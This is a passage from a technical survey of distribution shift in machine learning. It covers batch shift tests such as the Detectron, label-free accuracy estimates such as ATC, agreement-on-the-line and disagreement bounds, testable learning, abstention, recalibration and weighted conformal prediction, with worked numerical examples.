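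But the user has to know τ and may need an enormous number of examples. If source inputs fill a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 and τ is 0.1, covering the cube takes at least 3.9 billion examples. Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that without a minimum gap or another restriction, such as smooth densities, detection can be impossible even when source and OOD inputs never overlap. Any finite training set leaves spaces between its examples, and those spaces could contain either source or OOD inputs.

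This defence explains how detectors can do well on one benchmark and badly on another. It doesn't refute Li and colleagues, because the features of dogs and cats overlapped in their work, leaving no gap.

### Testing a batch of inputs

A batch of inputs can reveal a shift that is hard to detect from single inputs. Suppose a measurement follows N(0, 1) in the source and N(0.5, 1) in the target. Using this measurement to tell single target inputs from source inputs gives an AUROC of 0.64. But the average of 50 target inputs has a standard error of 0.14, so a test for an increase in the mean with a 5% false alarm rate detects the shift 97% of the time.

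A larger sample also makes the test more likely to detect shifts that are too small to matter. With 100,000 inputs, the same test detects a shift of 0.01 about 93% of the time. A user who monitors a busy system will therefore get alarms about harmless differences, and a very low p-value doesn't mean that the model's errors have increased.

Images and patient records have too many variables for a simple comparison of averages. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) reviews several alternatives. Black box shift detection measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the model's softmax outputs on source and target inputs. It reliably identifies several artificial image shifts with about 200 inputs. A classifier two-sample test trains a new classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs and raises an alarm if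 that classifier beats chance on held-out cases. Tests that reduce inputs to a few numbers can miss shifts that leave those numbers unchanged.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) compares how much each input variable contributes to the model's predictions in the source data and in the new data. In a linear model, a variable with a coefficient of zero contributes nothing, so a change in it doesn't trigger an alarm. This makes the test more relevant to the model than a test of raw inputs. But the test can still trigger an alarm when the predictions haven't changed. For example, if a model adds two variables and one rises by 1 while the other falls by 1, their contributions change but the prediction stays the same.

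### A test aimed at harmful shifts

Ginsberg and colleagues designed a test called the Detectron to detect only shifts that may make a model less accurate. They reason that if another classifier can do equally well on the source data and still disagree with the deployed model on the new inputs, the source data don't determine the right answers for those inputs.

The test trains new classifiers of the same type as the deployed model f. Each new classifier g minimises, up to a constant factor,

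Σ_source ℓ(g(x), y) + λ Σ_target ℓ̃(g(x), f(x)).

The first sum is the usual loss on labelled source cases. The second rewards g for spreading its probability evenly over the classes that f didn't choose. Ginsberg and colleagues set λ = 1/(m + 1), where m is the number of target inputs. With 50 target inputs, disagreeing on all of them is worth 50/51, slightly less than getting one more source case right, so source accuracy takes priority. Training also stops if accuracy on held-out source data falls by more than 5%.

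The test trains up to five such classifiers in turn, each on the target inputs where none of the earlier ones disagreed with f. The test statistic is the share of target inputs on which at least one classifier disagrees with f. A flexible classifier can learn to disagree on some source inputs too, so the test repeats the procedure 100 times with m fresh source inputs in place of the target inputs, as a baseline. It raises an alarm if the share for the target inputs is higher than in 95% of those runs. A second version compares the entropy of the classifiers' averaged predictions instead.

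Ginsberg and colleagues tried the test on a re-collected set of small photographs (CIFAR-10.1) and on tissue images from a different hospital (Camelyon17). They also tried it on data from heart patients in Switzerland and Long Beach, using a model trained on patients from Cleveland and Hungary. The table gives the test's power with 10, 20 and 50 target inputs, at a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Test | Photographs | Tissue images | Heart patients |
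|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron, entropy | 35%, 56%, 92% | 97%, 100%, 100% | 45%, 88%, 100% |
| Detectron, disagreement | 37%, 54%, 83% | 97%, 100%, 96% | 24%, 57%, 82% |
| Deep ensemble, entropy | 33%, 52%, 68% | 14%, 26%, 82% | 13%, 32%, 64% |
| Black box shift detection | 7%, 5%, 12% | 16%, 38%, 87% | 13%, 22%, 46% |
| Classifier two-sample test | 3%, 4%, 4% | 11%, 59%, 59% | 15%, 51%, 98% |

The Detectron's advantage is largest for small batches. With ten tissue images, it detected the shift 97% of the time, compared with 42% for the best other method tested. With 50 heart patients, a classifier two-sample test did almost as well as the Detectron.

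All three shifts reduce accuracy, so these figures don't show how often the test ignores harmless ones. The heart data show why looking at the inputs isn't enough. Ginsberg and colleagues report that each variable had a similar distribution in both groups of patients, but a simple network's AUROC for predicting disease fell from 0.85 to 0.42. That is worse than chance, so p(y|x) may have changed as well. The Detectron can't check for such a change, and Ginsberg and colleagues assume covariate shift throughout.

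The test also depends on the type of classifier. If f is a straight line fitted to data with a curved boundary, other lines that fit the source may agree with f far from the source data, even though all of them are wrong there, and the test then detects no shift. If the classifiers are very flexible or train for too long, they learn to disagree on source and target alike, so comparing disagreement between the two no longer reveals a shift.

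An alarm from the Detectron shows that the source data do not determine the answers, but f's answers may still be right. In the experiments on photographs, however, accuracy on the remaining inputs rose as the classifiers removed those they disagreed on, so the removed inputs tended to be ones that f misclassified.

### Models with unknown training data

All these methods compare new inputs with a known source, but users of large pretrained models often know little about the training data. Li and colleagues tested 54 image models on ImageNet-OOD, whose images come from the larger ImageNet-21K collection. Some of the models had been trained on ImageNet-21K before their final training on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. These models were much better at detecting the ImageNet-OOD images, although their accuracy on ImageNet was about the same as that of other strong models. A user who didn't know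 about the earlier training could wrongly conclude that these models would detect any new class equally well.

Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model, after training it on sentence pairs from many genres to decide whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or does neither. It was 96% accurate on these source pairs. When 95% of source pairs passed the confidence checks, 95% to 96% of pairs based on image captions also passed, so the checks detected the shift no better than chance. For pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia, the paper reports a pass rate of over 92% in its text but 83% to 88% in its table.

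The missed alarms on image captions may be harmless. That dataset uses the same three labels, and a model trained on many genres may label most of its pairs correctly. Pretraining can extend a model's domain of validity well beyond the data of its final task, and distance from those data then predicts the model's errors less well.

Density doesn't solve the problem for text either. Le Lan and Dinh note that the probability of a text depends on choices such as how the model splits it into tokens (word fragments). Probability also falls with every added token, so a long ordinary report can be far less probable than a short piece of nonsense.

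The Detectron needs the labelled source data, and its baseline alone takes up to 500 short training runs. That is impractical for most users of a large model and impossible for those who can't retrain it. Both groups can still run a two-sample test if they replace the unknown training set with a reference set of inputs on which they have already checked the model's answers. An alarm then means the current inputs differ from the checked ones, which is a reason to label some of the new inputs.

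## Can accuracy in a new domain be estimated or certified without labels?

Several methods go beyond flagging unusual inputs and estimate how accurate the model is in the target domain, using labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. Those data alone are compatible with any accuracy from 0 to 100%, so each method also needs an assumption about how the target labels relate to the inputs, and its estimate is reliable only when that assumption holds.

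### Counting confident predictions

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the classifier's average confidence. If its top probabilities on the target inputs average 80%, the estimated accuracy is 80%. This estimate is correct if the classifier is calibrated on the target, but a user without target labels can only calibrate it on the source.

Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues proposed after their impossibility result, estimates target accuracy as the share of target inputs whose confidence is above a threshold. The user sets the threshold so that the share of held-back source cases above it equals the classifier's accuracy on those cases. If the classifier is 90% accurate on the source, 10% of source cases fall below the threshold. If 25% of target inputs fall below it, the estimate is 75%. The confidences don't need to be correct probabilities.

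ATC doesn't assume that every prediction above the threshold is right. In the source, the threshold makes the number of confident errors equal to the number of unconfident correct answers, so the two cancel. In the target,

estimated error − true error = share right but below the threshold − share wrong but above it.

Suppose that 25 of 100 target inputs fall below the threshold, so the estimated error is 25%. The model gets 10 of those 25 right and 15 wrong. If it also gets 10 inputs above the threshold wrong, the true error is 25% and the estimate is exact. If it gets 30 of them wrong, the true error is 45%, but the estimate is still 25%. Without labels, the user can't tell these cases apart, because they only see how many inputs fall below the threshold.

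Garg and colleagues prove that the cancellation still holds under one kind of shift. To put numbers on their example, suppose a classifier adds two features. The reliable feature always points to the correct class, with a strength spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.1. The other is a shortcut with a fixed strength of 0.3 that points to the wrong class in 20% of source cases. The classifier is wrong only when the shortcut points to the wrong class and the reliable feature is weaker than 0.3, which happens in 4% of source cases. The ATC threshold then selects the cases where the total is within 0.1 of zero, which also make up 4%.

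If the shortcut misleads the classifier in half of the target cases, both shares rise to 10%, so ATC's estimate is exact. If the shortcut instead stays as it was and the reliable feature weakens, ranging only from 0.1 to 0.35, the true error is 16% but ATC's estimate is 12%. Garg and colleagues acknowledge this failure and expect ATC to work only when confident errors and unconfident correct answers stay equally common.

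They compared ATC on image and text datasets with average confidence and with a method that trains two networks on the same data using different random seeds. That method estimates the error rate as the share of target inputs on which the two networks disagree. The table gives the average error of each method's accuracy estimates in percentage points.

| Shift | Average confidence | Two networks | ATC |
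|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to re-collected photographs and sketches | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images to later years and single regions | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Product reviews to new reviewers | 2.4 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| Online comments to comments that mention particular groups | 11.0 | 16.7 | 7.1 |
| Living things, same subgroups | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
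| Objects, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

In the last two rows, the classifier learned a broad class from some of its subgroups and then had to recognise others, as if it had learned "dog" from terriers and later saw greyhounds. ATC still did better than the alternatives, but its estimates were off by an average of 18 points, which is too much for most uses.

ATC estimated accuracy on ImageNet with an error of less than one point, without using any labels. But a user with only unlabelled inputs can't be sure whether a new shift is more like the one in the first row of the table or the one in the last.

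Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, compared several such methods on 11 image datasets. The methods usually overestimated accuracy, which is the more dangerous error, and did so by more when the true accuracy was lower. A method can therefore look accurate when averaged over all shifts and still be least reliable for the models that most need replacing.

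One cause of overestimated accuracy is that networks can be highly confident on inputs far from their training data. Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *Distance Matters for Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, add a distance check that flags target inputs whose features are too far from those of the training data, so that the estimate doesn't rely on the classifier's confidence in them. If flagged inputs count as errors, and 5% of all inputs are above the ATC threshold but flagged, an estimate of 75% falls to 70%.

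The correction helps if the model's confidence is misleading mainly on distant inputs. It makes the accuracy estimate too low for digits with blacked-out corners, which look unusual but are easy to classify. It doesn't help with the dogs whose features overlapped with those of cats. Neither version of ATC can account for concept shift, such as when another institute assigns different codes to the same job descriptions.

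### Using agreement between many models

Two networks can make the same mistake, so they can disagree less often than they err. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) therefore uses the change in agreement from source to target instead of equating disagreement with error.

It builds on accuracy-on-the-line, an earlier observation by Miller and colleagues. On many benchmarks, plotting many models' source accuracy against their target accuracy gives points close to a straight line. Both axes use the probit scale, Φ⁻¹, which converts a probability into the corresponding point on a standard normal distribution. Anyone who knew the line could estimate a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy, but finding the line requires target labels.

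Baek and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of neural networks usually follows nearly the same line. Agreement needs no labels, so a user can measure it in both domains for every pair of networks and fit

Φ⁻¹(target agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b.

The user then puts a model's source accuracy into the same formula. For CIFAR-10.1, the re-collected set of small photographs, the fit gave a = 0.857 and b = −0.205. A network with 95% source accuracy has a probit value of 1.645, which the formula converts to 1.205 for the target, a predicted accuracy of 88.6%. The line fitted with target labels gives 87.9%.

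A refined version also uses the target agreements of the model in question. For each pair of models, the assumption of a shared line implies that

average target accuracy = target agreement + a × (average source accuracy − source agreement),

with everything on the probit scale. Each pair supplies one equation and each model has one unknown accuracy, so the user needs at least three models. They don't have to come from separate training runs. Using snapshots of a single network at different stages of training, Baek and colleagues estimated its accuracy with an average error of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on a re-collected version of ImageNet.

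| Target | Strength of the agreement line (R²) | Error of the refined method | Error of ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-collected small photographs (CIFAR-10.1) | 0.997 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Re-collected ImageNet | 0.993 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Satellite images | 0.995 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 0.226 | 5.5 | 11.9 |
| Wildlife photographs from other cameras | 0.424 | 5.0 | 12.1 |

The method has an advantage over ATC, because the user can check without labels whether the agreements lie on a line. On the tissue and wildlife images, neither the agreements nor the accuracies did, so the user would have had a warning. Baek and colleagues say their method beats earlier ones even there, but average confidence, with an error of 4.5 points, did slightly better on the wildlife images.

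The check is useful but relies on the same unexplained pattern as the estimate. Baek and colleagues found no prior reason to expect agreement and accuracy to share a line, and the match disappeared for other kinds of model, such as random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers. They don't claim that it holds for every shift. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) also concludes that neither kind of line always holds. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) adapts the method to foundation models, which are large pretrained models reused for many tasks.

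A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the label in the source without being reliably connected to it, like the shortcut above. According to *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023), naively applying the agreement method when such correlations are present would systematically overestimate accuracy. Models that rely on the same shortcut can make the same errors, which keeps their agreement high.

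Like ATC, the method also misses concept shift, because agreement doesn't depend on the target labels.

### Searching for a plausible worst case

A user might prefer an upper limit on the error to an estimate that is often too optimistic. Rosenfeld and Garg compute such a limit by training a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the deployed model on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. The Detectron uses a similar search, but it raises an alarm instead of bounding the error.

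They start from an identity. Call the share of target inputs on which two classifiers disagree, minus the share of source inputs on which they disagree, the disagreement discrepancy. If the true labelling rule takes the place of the second classifier, its disagreement with the model is the model's error, so

target error = source error + discrepancy between the model and the true labels.

The user can't compute the last term, but can compute the discrepancy between the model and the critic. If the critic's is at least as large, it can replace the unknown term, which gives

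target error ≤ source error + critic's discrepancy + √((n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2n_S n_T)).

The square root allows for chance in samples of n_S source and n_T target cases, and the bound may fail with probability δ. Suppose the model has a source error of 10%, and the critic disagrees with it on 30% of target inputs and 5% of source inputs. With 10,000 cases from each domain and δ = 1%, the bound on target error is 10 + (30 − 5) + 3.4, or about 38%. Small samples make the bound loose. Some shifts in the experiments had as few as 68 target cases, for which the square root alone adds over 18 points.

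This bound concerns only the deployed model, whereas the older bound with the distance d covers every pair of rules in the family, so the newer one is easier to compute and usually much tighter.

The assumption is that the true labels are no worse for the model than the worst labelling the critic can represent. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear critics that take either the network's features or its final class scores as input. They argue that nobody chooses the true labels to make a particular model fail, and that simple functions of a network's features often remain accurate under a shift. So if no simple critic can disagree much with the model, it is more likely that the model's error is low than that the true labels follow a very complicated rule.

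This is a reasonable argument about what is likely, but it isn't independent evidence. As they point out, the assumption is equivalent to the bound apart from the allowance for chance. In the earlier example with 100 source and 100 target points alternating on a line, a critic restricted to threshold rules can achieve a discrepancy of at most 1%. A model that predicts 0 everywhere has no source error, so the bound would be about 1% before the allowance for chance, but the model's true error on the target points is 100%.

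| Method | Average error, in points | True error no higher than estimated |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.6 | 12% of cases |
| ATC | 6.7 | 30% |
| Critic on class scores | 15.0 | 99% |
| Critic on class scores, without the allowance for chance | 8.3 | 76% |
| Critic on features | 28.1 | 100% |

In these tests, ATC overestimated accuracy in 70% of cases, by 8.4 points on average. The bound almost never did, but its average error was more than twice as large. That larger error may be acceptable to a user deciding whether a model is safe to deploy, but probably not to one choosing the best of several models.

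The table excludes networks trained with a penalty on features that differ between source and target (domain-adversarial training). For these, the bound on class scores held in only 75% of cases, as Rosenfeld and Garg had predicted. A critic that agrees with the model on the source and disagrees on the target can also be used to tell the two domains apart. For example, if the discrepancy is 60% and the domains are equally common, guessing that an input is from the target when the two disagree, and from the source otherwise, is right 80% of the time. If the features hide the domain, the discrepancy must therefore be small, whatever the labels are.

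The bound also depends on how the critic is trained. The count of disagreements isn't a smooth function, so training optimises a substitute loss. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) warns that a poor substitute can miss the worst critic, in which case the bound looks tighter and may be false.

### A field test at sea

A recent test on radar shows how badly confidence-based estimates can do outside the usual benchmarks. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (Zang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses 71 recordings from a coastal radar in Yantai, China, which observed two steel buoys and passing cargo ships over three days in different sea conditions. Waves also reflect radar signals, and these reflections change with the weather. Zang and colleagues trained eight detectors on one recording each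 and estimated their error rates on the other 70, which gives 560 estimates.

In the simplest task, deciding whether a target is present, average confidence was off by 32 points and ATC by 27. Both greatly underestimated the error of the worst detectors. These figures weight each range of true error rates equally, which emphasises bad cases more than Garg and colleagues' averages do, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. But a user who relied on ATC to decide when to retrain a detector would have missed many of the cases where retraining mattered.

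Zang and colleagues propose estimating the error rate as the smallest average change that would turn the detector's predicted probabilities into labels with the same class frequencies as the training data. Suppose that 30% of training cases contained a target and the detector is now certain that no case does. Average confidence gives an estimated error rate of 0, while the new method gives 30%. On the radar data, the new method's estimates were off by 3.8 points, and those from a version with a threshold were off by 2.2. With five classes instead of two, they were off by 9.5 and 6.2 points, compared with 31 for the better version of ATC.

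The improvement depends on the class frequencies staying the same, which Zang and colleagues assume. If the ships and buoys were gone, a detector that correctly reported nothing would still get an estimated error of 30%. Even when the frequencies do stay the same, a detector that confidently misses some targets and raises an equal number of false alarms gets an estimated error of zero, because its predictions have the right frequencies.

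The radar study covers a single application and tests its authors' own method, so it doesn't establish that the new estimates are better in general. It does show that ATC's accuracy on photographs may not carry over to other kinds of data. For now, estimates made without labels are reasonable for deciding which new domains to audit first, but none of these results justifies replacing the audit with an estimate.

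### Certificates from an algorithm that may refuse

All the estimates above return a number for every target domain, including those where they fail. An alternative is to let the algorithm refuse. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, define a setting in which an algorithm receives labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. It must either reject or accept, and if it accepts, it returns a classifier. It has to meet two requirements, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

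- Soundness: if the algorithm accepts, the classifier's target error is at most ε.
- Completeness: if the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, the algorithm accepts.

Completeness rules out an algorithm that always rejects. It doesn't require the algorithm to accept harmless shifts, so a rejection isn't evidence that a classifier would fail. Soundness must hold for every distribution of target inputs, even one that doesn't overlap with the source. But the basic version assumes that some rule in a known family labels both domains without error.

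The main example is the halfspace, a rule that assigns a different class to each side of a flat boundary. If the boundary passes through the origin, the algorithm can estimate its direction from the source labels and then check how many target inputs are too close to that boundary to classify reliably.

In two dimensions, suppose the source data determine the direction of a straight boundary through the origin to within one degree either way. The possible boundaries sweep out two wedges, and every input outside the wedges gets the same label whichever boundary is correct. The wedges cover 4 of the 360 degrees around the origin, so they contain about 1.1% of source inputs if these are spread evenly in all directions. If 0.5% of target inputs fall inside the wedges, the algorithm can accept, because the error can't exceed 0.5%, but if 20% do, it should reject. The target inputs can be much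 further out than any source input, because the algorithm relies on the assumption that the same straight boundary continues there.

A boundary that doesn't pass through the origin can be so far from it that nearly all source examples have the same label. The source data then provide little information about the boundary's position, and the number of examples needed to locate it precisely grows exponentially with the number of features. Klivans and colleagues instead predict the common label everywhere and check that the side with few source examples also has few target examples.

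They do this by comparing moments, which are averages of powers and products of the features. Suppose a single feature follows N(0, 1) in the source, and the boundary is at 5. If the average of x² in the target is also 1, at most 1/25 of target inputs, or 4%, can lie beyond 5. If the average of x⁴ also matches its source value of 3, the limit drops to 3/625, or about 0.5%. Matching more moments gives a stronger guarantee but takes longer to check.

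The table gives running times for d features, where O(·) leaves out constant factors.

| Family of rules | Source inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Halfspaces through the origin | Log-concave, with equal variance in all directions | Polynomial in d/ε |
| All halfspaces, no label errors | Standard normal | d^O(log 1/ε) |
| All halfspaces, with label errors | Standard normal or uniform on ±1 | About d^O(1/ε²) |
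| Decision trees with s nodes | Uniform on ±1 | d^O(log(s/ε)) |

Log-concave distributions include the normal distribution and many others with a single peak. For a target error of 10%, 1/ε² is 100 and log 1/ε is about 2.3, so the third row is infeasible for realistic data, whereas the second may be manageable. For some families, providing the certificate takes much more computation than learning alone. Ordinary learning of convex sets takes time that grows roughly as 2 to the power √d, but any algorithm that also provides the certificate needs time exponential in d.

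*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to neural networks that predict numbers. It gives a polynomial-time algorithm for networks with one hidden layer, provided the source inputs meet certain conditions. This is a considerable advance on halfspaces, but such networks are still far from the ones people deploy.

In practice, no rule in the family may fit both domains perfectly. For this case, Klivans and colleagues weaken soundness to require only that an accepted classifier's target error be at most ε plus a constant multiple of λ, where λ is the lowest joint error of any rule in the family. They prove that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on λ.

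Suppose the target inputs have the same distribution as the source inputs, but every label is reversed. The algorithm has to accept, and its classifier is wrong on nearly every target case. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee is empty because any rule's source and target errors now add up to 1, so λ = 1. As in the alternating-points example, the user can't determine λ without target labels. The certificate therefore lets the user test how far the inputs have moved instead of assuming it, but the user must still assume something about how the source and target labels are related.

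### Abstaining on single inputs

Rejecting a whole domain is wasteful if the model handles most of it well. In PQ learning, a related setting that Klivans and colleagues discuss, the algorithm returns a classifier and a region of inputs where the user can trust it. The classifier must make few errors on target inputs inside the region, and few source inputs may fall outside the region. The algorithm can also provide the earlier certificate, since the user can reject the domain if too many target inputs fall outside the region. But the only known general methods need computations that researchers believe are slow even for simple families of rules.

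Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, study a practical version without such guarantees. They give each input an incompetence score, based for example on the model's low confidence or the input's distance from the training features, and accept the model's answer if the score is below a threshold. The accepted inputs form the competence region. This approach should accept an input from a new domain if the model is likely to be right about it, unlike an OOD detector that tries to reject everything unfamiliar.

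Whether using a threshold to reject inputs is worthwhile depends on how many answers the user loses. Suppose a model is 70% accurate in a new domain, and the threshold accepts 60% of inputs, on which the model is 85% accurate. The model must then be right on 47.5% of the rejected inputs.

Müller and colleagues found that accuracy fell as the scores rose, and that it was considerably higher inside the region than in the domain as a whole. But in some of the domains they tested, the scores weren't good enough to give a favourable balance between accuracy and rejections. Classifiers trained specifically to generalise to new domains were no more accurate inside the region than ordinary ones.

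A threshold chosen on source data can control the share of source inputs that the model answers, but not its accuracy on the target inputs it answers. Controlling that accuracy requires the relationship between score and error to stay the same in the target, which is close to what ATC assumes. If the relationship weakens but doesn't disappear, abstention still reduces the harm because the user avoids some of the errors.

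| Method | Data needed besides labelled source cases and unlabelled target inputs | Assumption | A shift that breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATC | None | Confident errors and unconfident correct answers stay equally common | New subgroups that the model confidently mislabels |
| ATC with a distance check | Features of the training data | Confidence is unreliable only far from the training data | Dogs whose features overlap with those of cats |
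| Agreement between models | Predictions from at least three networks | Agreement and accuracy follow the same line | A shortcut shared by all the networks stops working |
| Comparison with training class frequencies | None | Class frequencies stay the same | Ships and buoys become rarer |
| Disagreement bound | The network's features or class scores | Some simple critic is at least as unfavourable to the model as the true labels | Labels that alternate between neighbouring source and target points |
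| Testable learning | Source inputs from a suitable distribution | One rule in the family fits both domains well | The same inputs with reversed labels |
| Competence region | An incompetence score | Inputs with low scores have few errors in the target too | Another institute's codes for the same job descriptions |

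## What can recalibration repair?

A user who suspects that a model is overconfident in a new domain can recalibrate it by changing its stated probabilities or the width of its intervals. Haußmann and colleagues list recalibration among the remedies for domain shift. But recalibration doesn't change the relation the model has learned, so it can make the stated uncertainty match the model's errors without reducing them.

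In the sine example, the straight line predicts 2.89 at x = 3, where the true value is 0.14. An interval centred on the prediction has to run from at least 0.14 to 5.64 to contain the true value. Someone who knew only that a sine lies between −1 and 1 could give a much narrower interval without using the model.

Recalibration also requires information about how large the errors are in the target. Target labels provide this directly. Without them, the user has to rely on source data, on unlabelled target inputs plus an assumption about the shift, or on their own chosen limit for the shift.

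### Temperature scaling under a shift

Temperature scaling divides all of a classifier's scores by one number, the temperature τ. The user chooses the τ that gives the true classes of held-out source cases the highest average log probability. The top class stays the same for every input, so accuracy doesn't change.

Suppose a two-class classifier always scores its preferred class 4 points above the other, which gives it a confidence of 98%. In the source, 90% of the photographs are clear and 10% are blurred. The classifier is right on 95% of the clear ones and 55% of the blurred ones, so its overall accuracy is 91%. A temperature of 1.73 lowers its confidence to match.

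If half of the target photographs are blurred, accuracy falls to 75%, but the recalibrated classifier still assigns its predictions a probability of 91%. This happens even though p(y|x) is the same in both domains, because calibration averages over all inputs assigned the same probability, and the mix of inputs has changed. The right temperature for the target is 3.64, which can't be estimated from source data because it depends on how many target photographs are blurred.

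Concept shift can make it impossible to calibrate a classifier by temperature scaling. If the target labels follow a different convention and a two-class classifier's top class is right only 40% of the time, its confidence should be 40%, but no positive temperature can bring the top probability below 50%.

### One output for both kinds of uncertainty

A temperature-scaled classifier also cannot indicate that an input belongs to none of its classes. A common addition is the reject-or-classify rule, under which the classifier declines to answer if a separate measure of the input's unfamiliarity exceeds a threshold. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, object that this rule treats every rejection as certain and ignores how easy the input is to classify.

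Their method adds an "unfamiliar" class. They take held-back source images, relabel the most unfamiliar 5% as members of the new class, and fit a curve that converts unfamiliarity into a score. The softmax function then turns the scores of all the classes into probabilities that add up to 100%. If "cat" has a score of 4, "dog" 1 and "unfamiliar" 3, the probabilities are 70.5%, 3.5% and 26%. A reject-or-classify method would instead return either 95% cat and 5% dog, or 100% unfamiliar.

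Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz calibrated both methods on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested them on several other collections. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points when familiarity is measured by the classifier's highest raw score.

| Test images | Reject-or-classify | Unified calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Re-collected ImageNet photographs | 14.5 | 14.4 |
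| Corrupted photographs | 48.0 | 47.6 |
| Artistic renditions | 56.3 | 55.3 |
| Unseen classes that resemble known ones (NINCO) | 40.3 | 37.0 |
| Unseen classes that are easier to distinguish (iNaturalist) | 22.6 | 17.3 |

Unified calibration helped with unseen classes but made little difference to known classes whose appearance had changed. With a nearest-neighbour measure of unfamiliarity, it increased the error by 1.6 points on corrupted photographs and by 2.9 points on artistic renditions.

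The classifier in both columns was already temperature-scaled, but the figures don't isolate the effect of scaling. A corrupted photograph of a cat should still get the label "cat", so each rejection under reject-or-classify counts as a fully confident mistake. Ovadia and colleagues provide more direct evidence. In their comparison, recalibrated classifiers fell short on shifted data.

The small gains make sense because the method learns everything from the source. Its examples of unfamiliar images are only the oddest source images, which may have little in common with an artistic rendition. Like Aldoma and colleagues, Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz consider only the source's p(y|x) and p(x), so their method misses concept shift. They also acknowledge that the class scores can grow larger than the "unfamiliar" score, which makes the classifier confident where it has seen little data. They suggest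 that estimating uncertainty may be impossible without strong assumptions, citing Goodman's point that two examples can be alike or different in countless ways.

### Weighting the held-back cases

Unlabelled target inputs would reveal the larger share of blurred photographs, and the user could then give blurred source cases more weight. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, apply this idea to conformal prediction:

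1. Compute an error score for each of N held-back source cases, as in ordinary conformal prediction.
2. Estimate the density ratio w(x), for example by training a classifier to tell target inputs from source inputs and taking its odds. Only relative sizes matter, so any constant factor cancels.
3. For a new input x, give each held-back case i the weight w(xᵢ)/(Σⱼ w(xⱼ) + w(x)). The remaining weight belongs to the new case, whose error is unknown, so place it at an infinite score.
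4. Go through the scores from smallest to largest, adding up the weights, until the total reaches the desired coverage. The score at that point is the threshold.
5. Include every outcome whose score is no larger than the threshold.

If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary method. Suppose the physicist holds back 99 simulated collisions. The 90 low-energy collisions have error scores up to 0.3, and the nine high-energy ones have scores of 0.5, 0.55 and so on up to 0.9. For 90% coverage, the ordinary threshold is the 90th smallest score, 0.3, which excludes every high-energy score. If half of the real collisions have high energy, coverage falls to about 50%.

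High-energy collisions are then ten times as common relative to low-energy ones as they were in the simulation, so each high-energy case gets a weight of 10 instead of 1. For a new low-energy collision, the total weight is 90 + 90 + 1 = 181, and 90% of that is 162.9. The low-energy cases contribute 90, and it takes eight high-energy cases to cover the remaining 72.9, so the threshold is 0.85. For a new high-energy collision, the threshold is 0.9.

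Tibshirani and colleagues prove that the sets have at least the desired coverage if p(y|x) stays the same, the density ratio is correct and the source support includes the target's. They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with five input variables, and created a covariate shift by resampling. With a target of 90%, ordinary intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted cases, while weighted intervals covered 90.8% with the true density ratio and 91.0% with an estimated one.

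This shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, as they did here by construction, but not that they hold for real shifts. In the earlier normal-distribution example, y is x plus noise in the source and x + c plus noise in the target. A perfect source model has 90% coverage in the source with a half-width of 1.64. Its errors don't depend on x, so weighting leaves that width unchanged. If c = 3, coverage in the target falls to 9%, even with a perfect density ratio.

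Han and colleagues mention newer methods that avoid estimating the density ratio directly when there are many variables, or that use unlabelled target inputs to adjust scores and thresholds. The methods with guarantees still need assumptions about how source and target are related.

### What weighting costs

When a few cases get most of the weight, the threshold depends on those few. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of cases is

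n̂ = (Σ w(xᵢ))² / Σ w(xᵢ)².

If source inputs follow N(0, 1) and target inputs follow N(m, 1), then w(x) = exp(mx − m²/2). Over the source, w averages 1 and w² averages exp(m²), so n held-back cases have an effective sample size of about n·exp(−m²). The table applies this to 10,000 cases. Its last column is the standard deviation of coverage, in percentage points, for an ordinary 90% threshold set with a number of cases equal to the effective sample size.

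| Target mean m | Effective number of cases | Variation in coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 3,680 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 183 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1 | Too few cases for an estimate |

Tibshirani and colleagues found that, in practice, the coverage of their weighted intervals varied about as much as that of ordinary intervals based on n̂ cases.

The formula will usually give a number larger than 1 when applied to an actual sample at m = 3. The average of w² depends mostly on inputs near x = 6, but a sample of 10,000 source cases almost never contains any. The result is therefore most reassuring when the sample has missed those inputs.

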